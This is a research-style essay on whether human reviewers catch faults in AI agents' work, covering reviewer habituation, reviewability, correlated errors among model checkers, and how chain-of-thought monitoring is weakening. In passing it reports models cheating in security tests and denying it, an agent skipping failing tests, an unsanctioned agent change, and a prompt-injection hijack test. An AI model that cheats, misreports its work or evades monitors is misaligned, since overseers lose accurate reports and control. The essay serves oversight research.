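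For boundary review, the developer's independence matters less than whether they read the code. The time a change takes to merge is only a weak indication of that. In May 2025 the median agent change in Agarwal and colleagues' sample merged about 20 minutes after submission. By early 2026 the median had risen to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for human changes. Amplifying's medians in mid-2026 ranged from 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex to 4.3 hours for Cursor, though its sample had only 230 changes across six agents. Even 11 minutes is ample if the developer studied the code in their own editor before submitting it, and a change that waits eight hours may get only ten seconds of attention at the end.

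The same weakness affects the most direct study of whether reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. From the first tenth of the reviewers' experience to the last, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

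Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this, though they checked several alternatives. The typical pull request did not get smaller, and approval of human changes in the same repositories fell over the period. Approval also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar, which counts against the agents having simply improved for everyone. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely, but the fall in comments suggests they inspected it less closely.

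That argument assumes that comments measure how closely reviewers inspect code. If the code improves, a reviewer who reads every line will also find less to comment on and approve more of it. Developers updated the main agents during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have learned with experience which tasks suit an agent and how to describe them, and so received better code. The study shows that approval became more frequent and suggests that reviewers may have checked less, but distinguishing habituation from well-founded trust would require code with known faults.

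Agarwal and colleagues note that they found the opposite trend, towards more oversight. The two findings are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues measure whether a change gets any human review, while Yu and colleagues measure what repeat reviewers do when they give one. A project could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to nearly all of them while each review became more superficial.

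In other records, people do push back. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 39% of agents' closed pull requests (4,274 of 11,048) were rejected. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human changes, although projects merged them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused an AI agent's unsanctioned change to an open-source project in July 2026.

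Reviewers who approved everything unread could not have produced these results, so it would be wrong to claim that people generally rubber-stamp agents' code. But rejection rates and the number of review rounds, like approval rates, do not measure what share of the faulty changes people stopped. A project may close a pull request because someone else has already fixed the problem, and extra rounds of review may mean that the code was worse rather than that the reviewer was more careful.

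Even a careful approval may not apply to the code that takes effect. GitHub records which version of a change the reviewer approved, but it cancels the approval when the code later changes only if the project has turned on that protection. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes a case in which the code changed after approval and the approval still stood. An auditor should therefore compare the version the reviewer saw with the version that went live before counting the approval.

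## What a finished output hides from its reviewer

A reviewer can read the right version in full and still approve a mistake. In the spoiled-food example, the summary lists a confirmed weather event because the weather agent matched Laura's address to a storm that missed her suburb. The amount would be correct for a valid claim, and nothing else in the summary contradicts the weather event. Spending another hour on the summary would not help, because it doesn't include the information that would expose the mistake.

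Reviewability is the share of faults that a competent, unhurried reviewer could find from the material supplied. Attentiveness is the share of those findable faults that the actual reviewer finds. The catch rate, or the share of all faults that the reviewer finds, is therefore reviewability times attentiveness. If a summary exposes only 40% of faults, a reviewer who finds every exposed fault has a catch rate of 40%, and training, rest or better pay can't raise it.

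### Where a fault is visible

A reviewer can find some faults by examining the output, some only by examining the record of the steps that produced it, and some only by checking the world outside the system.

| Where the fault is visible | In an insurance claim | In a software change | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the output | The items add up to A$250, but the payment is A$520 | The new code deletes files before it copies them | Time to read closely |
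| Only in the record of steps | The fraud check timed out and no agent ran it again | An agent skipped a failing test | The relevant part of the record |
| Only in the world | The power was off for two hours, but the customer claimed 20 | The code matches its specification, but the specification misstates a tax rule | Evidence from outside the collective |

Dropped data and unauthorised sources also belong in the middle row. An average looks the same whether it covers 980 customer records or all 1,000, and a price from a website the company has banned looks like any other price.

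The same fault can belong in different rows, depending on what the agents save and show. If the summary prints the storm's location beside Laura's address, the wrong suburb is visible in the output. If the weather agent saved the location but the summary omits it, the error is visible only in the record. If the agent saved only the word "confirmed", someone has to look up the storm. A company can therefore make some faults visible without requiring the reviewer to concentrate harder. But better records won't reveal that a customer's statement was false if every agent copied it faithfully.

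### Right numbers from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. The team there tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way scientists would accept. It runs the agents under set conditions, then examines their outputs and logs.

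One task used video of fruit flies near a small light that turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average the results across the group. It produced a tidy file, and the final values fell within the test's tolerance. But the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the agent had used one fly as a stand-in for all of them. The team discovered this only when it looked at the steps.

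Suppose five flies move at 4, 6, 10, 14 and 16 millimetres a second. Their average speed is 10, so an agent that uses only the third fly gets the right average by luck, while an agent that uses only the fifth reports 16. A scientist who approved the lucky result would also trust a method that could fail on the next video.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described an even less visible error in a task that labels when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the graph still looks plausible.

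These cases come from one laboratory that was looking for such problems, so they can't show how common the problems are. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) reports how often local errors appeared in 1,828 recorded runs of multi-agent systems on tasks with known answers. These errors, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail, did not individually determine the outcome. At least one appeared in 75.2% of failed runs and 54.3% of successful ones (140 of 258).

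An AI model flagged the errors. Two people independently audited 73 of them and both kept 64, but they found 21 that the model had missed. Many of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so the rates may not apply to current systems. The finding that a correct answer often follows a flawed process is more likely to last, since agents can recover from mistakes. In this collection, the agent that made an error corrected it or worked around it in about 35% of cases.

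Most of these errors do not make an approved output faulty. A competent reviewer would not refuse a sound payment because a web page failed to load the first time. A reviewer who refused every item with an error in its record would have rejected more than half of the successful runs. Access to the record can therefore lead reviewers to reject more good outputs as well as catch more bad ones, unless they know which errors matter.

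Some of these errors matter, even though none decided the outcome alone. Huang and colleagues restarted runs at the point of an error, with and without correcting it. In one system that answered exam questions, the correction turned 47.2% of failed runs into successes, compared with 1.0% for a restart alone. But in three of the seven setups, correction made no clear difference.

Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight from their fieldwork and interviews. The overseer needs knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet the builders of the systems they observed concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is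 easier to add than a usable account of what an agent did. The hypothetical insurer has made the same choice, giving its reviewer the power to refuse any claim but little chance to observe how the agents reached their conclusion.

### What gets lost between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used classification of these breakdowns in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Its latest version covers 1,642 runs from seven frameworks and sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification of the result. For example, an agent may withhold information that another needs, or proceed on an assumption instead of asking. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups to places where someone could check the work: each agent's instructions, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for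 calling the task complete. All three come before a boundary reviewer sees the output.

Information can disappear at a handover even when each agent acts reasonably. Suppose the weather agent writes, "Storm recorded 40 km from the address; no local data." The planner shortens this to "storm recorded near the address", and the audit agent summarizes it as "weather event confirmed". The storm is real, but the summary omits the doubt that would have prompted a check. If each handover has an 80% chance of preserving a caveat, only about 41% of caveats survive four handovers.

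The planner's "near" was also an assumption, and the audit agent presented it as a fact. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) grouped descriptions of what went wrong when agents failed at shared puzzles. In one group, 109 descriptions involved agents that moved without confirming the layout, 64 involved agents that stated incorrect counts without checking them, and 33 involved agents that stated the status of the work without checking it. An agent that receives a count can't tell from the number alone whether its partner counted or guessed.

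Stated confidence can grow as work passes through a pipeline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers until a correct minority view disappeared. A reviewer who received only the final probability would not see that the evidence was thin or that the agents had disagreed.

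Much of this research starts from failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds its classification from runs that ended incorrectly, and acknowledges that this does not capture every problem in correct ones. Such work is good at showing how communication breaks down, but it can't show how often a breakdown does harm. Huang and colleagues included successful runs, and 51 of the 225 local errors they found in those runs (about 23%) passed unrepaired into later work.

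Agents may also leave their own failures out of a report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK institute AISI, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Hacking tests are very different from insurance claims, so the rate of cheating may not carry over. The denials are more relevant, because many companies would investigate a doubtful result by asking the agent what it did.

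An agent that has to write a short summary may, without cheating, leave out a check that produced no result. A company could instead require a fixed list of the checks completed, failed and skipped, and have ordinary software fill it in from the tool records. This would also help when an agent misrepresents what a tool returned, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

### Why full logs don't solve the problem

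Logs are long even for simple work, which makes it hard to remedy this by giving the reviewer everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

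The runs that Cemri and colleagues studied were far longer, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Experts spent more than 20 hours on 150 of the runs. If the hypothetical insurer's claims produced logs of that length, the hurried reviewer would have to read nearly 700 lines a second.

Experts also disagree about what they find in a complete log. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators with software experience looked for the point where a run went wrong. All three chose exactly the same point in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) went through several rounds of review and discussion before agreeing on which agent was responsible and at which step.

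Those annotators knew they were looking at failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, so a boundary reviewer may get no warning that a run has failed. Deciding whether anything is wrong in a long log is harder than finding the cause of a known failure, so the annotators' agreement probably overstates how well a reviewer would do.

A log may also contain the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A note such as "the test keeps failing, so I'll skip it" could save a reviewer hours.

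But the absence of such a note proves little. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its answer. It may also leave out more as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded from AISI's pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

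One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that one recent model in AISI's mathematics tests managed problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better initial training and some changes in model design. It also found that later training can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls both measures imperfect.

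Much of this research is about AI monitors, which can read far more than a person can. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the common practice of having one advanced agent check another's actions and reasoning. A human who relies on the same text will also miss anything it leaves out. Reviewers should therefore treat the agent's reasons and the record of its actions as different kinds of evidence. If an agent writes that it consulted the weather record, the company can look for the query in a log that the agent can't edit, but no comparable log exists of why the agent trusted the answer.

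### How to measure reviewability

A company can measure reviewability by giving experts unlimited time and the same material its reviewers get, with known faults planted among sound items. The company records which faults the experts find and how long they take. The experts should know that faults may be present, because the test is meant to assess the material, not their vigilance.

The experts should also have to identify each fault and point to the evidence for it. Otherwise, an expert who rejected everything would make the material look perfect. Several experts should see each item, and a fault counts as findable if at least one of them finds it. If the reviewer can open the policy or a public weather site during a normal review, the experts should be able to as well.

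Suppose the hypothetical insurer plants 50 faults and the experts find 19 of them from the summaries. Reviewability is 19/50, or 38%. The usual reviewer, working at normal speed, finds 12 of the same 19, so attentiveness is 12/19, or 63%, and the catch rate is 12/50, or 24%. Perfect attention would raise the catch rate only to 38%. The reviewer missed 38 faults, and catching 31 of them would require better material than the summaries. A reviewer who rejects some of those 31 by chance, without a good reason, would have a higher catch rate, so the insurer should count only the faults that the reviewer can explain.

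The figure depends on which faults the company plants. A summary would look excellent if all 50 were arithmetic errors and useless if all 50 were false customer statements. The mix should resemble the faults that the collective actually produces, as far as anyone knows, and the company should report the result for each type. Even with a good mix, 50 faults give an imprecise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the insurer's 38% runs from about 26% to 52%.

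The time taken matters as much as the share found, as these invented results from the same 50 faults show:

| Material supplied | Faults found | Reviewability | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19 | 38% | 2 minutes |
| Summary with links to the evidence | 33 | 66% | 6 minutes |
| Summary and full log | 36 | 72% | 40 minutes |

The full log exposes three more faults than the linked summary but takes almost seven times as long to check. A company that reported only the 72% would be describing a review its staff could never perform. In six hours, one reviewer could check nine claims with the full log or 60 with the linked summary.

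Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh use "reviewable" more broadly in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They draw on how courts review government decisions, and ask organisations to keep suitable records of the whole process, from commissioning and building a system to using and investigating it. An investigator could then question the decision to give one person 1,000 claims a day, whereas no test of the summaries would reveal that decision. But records that let an investigator reconstruct a bad payment in three weeks may not help the person who has only an afternoon to approve it.

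Monitorability is broader than reviewability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An insurer's AI collective could be highly monitorable to a specialist who has every log and an automated monitor, while its claims have low reviewability for someone who receives a half-page summary.

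### Making faults easier to find

Provenance, a record of where each part of an output came from, can make the evidence easier for the reviewer to reach. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. In Laura's case, clicking "weather event confirmed" could open the storm record beside a map of her address. The software should create the link from the actual query, because an agent that writes its own references may cite a record it never opened. Even a genuine link shows only where a statement came from, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the source supports it.

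Independent tests can expose faults that a reviewer could not find by reading the output. The insurer could recalculate each payment with an ordinary program and query the weather service separately, using the address from the policy. A second AI agent is a weaker test if it is likely to make the same mistake as the first. In the fly laboratory, Ryo used a simple graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The graph takes seconds to read and requires no knowledge of what the agent did. But it would not catch labels shifted by one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

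Smaller units of work also help, since a reviewer can follow a change of 200 lines more easily than one of 20,000. If agents submit each step of a long task separately, the reviewer can catch a bad assumption before later work depends on it. But smaller units mean more approvals. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also points out that parts can interact to produce failures that none of them shows alone, so checks on the parts can't replace a check on the whole. The 1,000 claims are already small units, but a reviewer who takes them one at a time may not notice that 300 of them rely on the same wrong storm. Grouping the claims by storm would make that easier to see.

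Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning the few cues that would let a particular user recognise a failure in time to act. But someone must choose those cues in advance, and a screen designed around known faults may hide new ones. The reviewer therefore still needs access to the full record.

### Explanations that win trust without exposing faults

A written explanation can raise reviewability if it contains something the reviewer can check, such as the distance between the storm and the customer's house. An explanation that only restates the conclusion in convincing language gives the reviewer nothing more to check and may make them less inclined to look for errors.

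Studies of chatbot users show that trust can depend on features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people mistook ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, for signs of accuracy. In other research, people preferred models that agreed with them more, and trusted them more. These findings give some reason to worry about human review, though professional reviewers may be more sceptical than chatbot users.

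Telling reviewers where an answer may be wrong can have a different effect. In the trial with 72 physicians, accuracy ratings raised scores, and these ratings directed attention to doubtful answers without arguing for them. The trial did not compare ratings with persuasive explanations, so it is stronger evidence for warnings than against explanations.

A company could test how an explanation affects boundary review by showing the same items to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with the explanation and one without, and counting catches and false alarms separately. Suppose each group sees 200 sound items and 20 faulty ones. Without the explanation, reviewers approve 160 of the sound items and stop 10 of the faulty ones, so 77% of their decisions are correct. With it, they approve 190 and stop seven, so 90% are correct. They would probably also feel more confident, and the queue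 would move faster, but their catch rate would fall from 50% to 35%.

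## What checks by other agents leave for the human

The human reviewer at the boundary of a self-supervising collective sees only the faults that other agents have missed. The agents' checks leave fewer faults to find, but those that remain are probably harder to spot, since checkers tend to find the obvious ones first. A reviewer who would catch most of the mistakes that agents make may therefore catch few of the ones that get past the other agents.

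Suppose the hypothetical insurer's agents make a mistake in 100 of the day's 1,000 claims, and internal checkers find and fix 80 of them, leaving the 20 faulty claims from the earlier examples. Suppose also that 75 of the original 100 mistakes are obvious, such as a wrong total, and 25 are hidden, such as a storm recorded in the wrong suburb.

| Kind of fault | Before internal checks | After internal checks | Reviewer's catch rate | Faults the reviewer catches |
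|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 75 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Hidden | 25 | 17 | 12% | 2.0 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 22% | 4.4 |

This reviewer would have caught 63% of the 100 original faults but, with the same skill and effort, catches only 22% of the 20 that remain. Faulty claims have also fallen from 10% of the queue to 2%, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see, so the real catch rate could be even lower.

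Evidence from software suggests that the faults left after earlier checks can be hard to catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter test. The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If one change in six were wrong to begin with, about 9% of the changes it accepted would be wrong. Because the reviewers were AI models, the result shows what a further internal check might leave behind, not how well a person would review. Shen and colleagues also warn that for 32 of the 55 changes, the stricter test may check for something the original request did not require, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals.

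### Independent and correlated checks

Two checks are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The share of faults that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. The insurer's agents miss 20% of the original faults and its reviewer would miss 37%, so independent checks would let through 0.20 × 0.37, or 7.4%. In fact 15.6% get through, more than twice as many, because both checks are weak on hidden faults.

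A formula that works whether or not the checks are independent is

share of faults that escape = *m* × (1 − *c*),

where *m* is the share that the agents miss and *c* is the human's catch rate on those missed faults. This *c* is the conditional catch rate. In the example it is 22%, which gives 0.20 × 0.78, or 15.6%. A company that tested its reviewer on a typical mix of agents' mistakes would get 63% instead and expect less than half as many escapes.

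Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same quantity in terms of correlation. If two checkers have miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The share of faults that both checkers miss is the share they would both miss if they were independent, plus an extra share due to their common weaknesses. This total can't exceed the smaller of their two miss rates. If the checkers miss 10% and 5% of faults, both miss 0.5% when they are independent, but 5% when the weaker checker catches none of the faults that the better one misses.

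### The same 1,053 commands, checked twice

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, paid testers saw a dangerous command among routine prompts, and a classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. The classifier stopped 937 of them, including 800 that people approved. People stopped 143, of which the classifier also stopped 137. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, people stopped six, a conditional catch rate of about 5%, and neither stopped the other 110.

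| | People stopped it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of all the commands, but only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the checks had been independent, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though six is a small number, because the 95% confidence interval for the 5% runs from about 2% to 11%.

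Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers refused 143 commands, but the classifier also caught 137 of those, so a count of refusals alone would make the testers' contribution look much larger than it was.

A low correlation between the two sets of misses is poor evidence that a human check is useful, particularly when one check is much weaker than the other. The correlation here is only 0.09, but people missed so many commands that it could not have been higher than 0.14, and at that value the human check would have added nothing.

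The testers judged commands that no classifier had screened first. A person who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may look less carefully, so the 5% could be too high when a classifier screens first. Like the 13.6%, it comes from single commands rather than finished work. Anthropic doesn't describe the 116 commands, so it is unclear whether they looked harmless or the testers were inattentive when they judged them. The experiment is good evidence that an overall catch rate can overstate what a person adds, but the insurer would have to measure its own conditional rate.

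### Errors that language models share

Agents that check one another may also miss the same faults, especially if they all run on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors in two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

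Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped, even after controlling for company and architecture. Using one model's answers to mark another's overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the marker's counted as correct.

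In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when models judged written answers without an answer key. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes overlapped more with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble a good judge, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found, across 130 models, that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

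Evidence that judges favour their own model family is less consistent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that found such a preference, including one that adjusted for answer quality. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges slightly favoured their own families and a third was harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect for any of three families. Even an impartial judge will still approve a mistake that it would have made itself, so impartiality shouldn't reassure a company much.

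Adding checkers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

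*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. Kohli's figure for human judges was higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, which is one reason to want a person among the checkers.

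Correlations between pairs of checkers can also understate how often the whole group fails together. For example, suppose three checkers review four faults. All three miss the first fault, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each checker misses half the faults and any two miss a quarter together, just as if they were independent. But all three together also miss a quarter of the faults, while three independent checkers would all miss only an eighth.

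*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a real case of this among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model built from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. All the models also failed the same 7.9% of programming tasks. If the insurer's claims resembled these tasks, no vote among the 67 models could have produced the right answer on the claims they all got wrong.

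Most of this research tests how models answer questions, whereas an internal checker may have tools, records and a specific instruction to look for mistakes. Checking work can be easier than producing it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 cases of their own code that a formal proof had shown to be vulnerable, and flagged 70. Even a model checking itself can therefore remove many faults, though the other 19 in this study would be left for a person.

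### Different models, evidence and incentives

Using models from different companies is the simplest way to make checks more independent, but the gain can be small. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs among 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But different-family pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and the other type of classifier showed no reduction. The second checker typically exposed only about 40% of the better checker's errors. A company might therefore gain more by choosing an accurate checker than by choosing one from a different family.

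*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a benefit from adding a second model to review code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Combining one of its reviews with one from another developer's model found 56.7%, which still left 65 errors undetected. But two reviews by the other model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may have come from that model being a better reviewer. Song also could not check many of the same-model records against the original output.

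Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same false evidence. Reid and colleagues describe four agents, running on models from more than one company, that were organising an event in 2025. One referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

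The insurer would have the same problem if three different models all relied on the weather agent's note that a storm was "confirmed" instead of querying the weather service themselves. A checker may also need protection from the arguments of the agent it checks. Anthropic designed a version of its command classifier to receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool results, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation from the agent can't influence it.

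A reviewer can be given facts without being given the agent's reasoning. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

People and agents often examine different evidence. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited an AI reviewer with finding a problem in raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. People, however, may know what a project is for. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI reviewers' findings with concerns that people had raised about instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers found 5–7% of the concerns that could be checked against facts, and at most 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should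 exist at all. The people who wrote the files acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed.

*PROBE* (2026) found a similar difference in software bugs. The best AI setup found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and the bugs found by separate runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers'. Both studies start from problems that people found, so they can't show what share of the agents' missed faults a person would catch. But they suggest that a knowledgeable reviewer can add far more than the testers did in Anthropic's experiment. The insurer's reviewer might add more by asking whether a claim makes sense for this customer than by rechecking a total that three agents have already calculated.

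Training agents on a checker's scores can reward whatever the checker misses, just as training on human approvals can reward whatever a tired reviewer accepts. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the scores from safety monitors out of the signals used to train the agents. Similarly, a human reviewer whose manager measures how often they agree with the audit agent has little reason to disagree.

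### When weak human review may be enough

A company could accept all this and still reasonably decide that weak human review is good enough. What matters to its customers is the harm that gets through, and strong internal checks may leave very little. If *F* is the number of faults the agents make each day and *L* is the average loss from one that takes effect, the expected daily loss is

*F* × *m* × (1 − *c*) × *L*.

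Suppose the insurer's agents make 100 faults a day and each one that escapes costs A$5,000. If the internal checkers miss 20%, the loss without a reviewer is A$100,000 a day, and a reviewer who catches 22% of the remaining faults saves about A$22,000. If the checkers miss only 1%, that loss falls to A$5,000 a day. A reviewer who catches 5% of the remaining faults then saves A$250 a day, less than the A$360 that six hours of their time costs at A$60 an hour.

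*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection of software. It acknowledges that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up, and that a model family may overlook the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. Its main remedy is to require several independent agents to agree before a change is accepted. But even if one objection can block a change, a fault that every agent misses will still get through, so the value of this check depends on how often that happens.

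The company therefore needs to know how many faults its checkers miss, which it can't learn by counting the faults they catch. People with full information would have to examine a random sample of the claims the agents passed. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of those claims is faulty, they would have to examine about 3,000 and find no faults. At 12 minutes each, this would take 600 hours, and a change of model could make the result out of date.

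Repeated tests can look more informative than they are. A test that Anthropic commissioned used hidden instructions to try to hijack Anthropic's agents, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded while the classifier was on. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but if repeating a scenario adds little information, the limit is closer to 4%. The same models also resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

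Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The insurer could ask two checkers separately whether a storm reached an address and whether it missed it. If both checkers answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Counting these contradictions gives a minimum number of shared errors but not a maximum, because two checkers that consistently place the storm in the wrong suburb will pass the test.

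The average loss must also include rare disasters. A mistake that costs A$2 million and occurs once in a million claims would happen about once every 1,000 days at the insurer, adding A$2,000 a day to the expected loss. A sample of 3,000 claims would almost certainly miss it. Errors that affect many claims at once have a similar effect, since one mistake about a storm could lead to 300 wrong payments before anyone noticed.

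Weak human review is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm, can be reversed and are unlikely to spread, and where someone has measured what the internal checks miss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Those reviewers would have to be much more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment to catch many of the commands that the classifier misses.

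## Testing whether reviewers catch faults

A company can look for signs of careful review in the records it already keeps. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each item, and how often the reviewer escalates an item or overrides the agents. These figures can show a sudden change, such as a reviewer starting to work twice as fast, but none of them measures the catch rate, and each has more than one possible explanation.

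| Sign | Tempting conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 99% of items | The reviewer isn't reading them | Only 1% are faulty, and the reviewer stops every one |
| Overrides nothing for a month | The agents are making no mistakes | The reviewer is reading nothing |
| Spends ten minutes on each item | The reviewer checks carefully | The item stays open while the reviewer answers email |
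| Edits 40% of items | The reviewer is engaged | The edits tidy the wording and leave a wrong payment in place |

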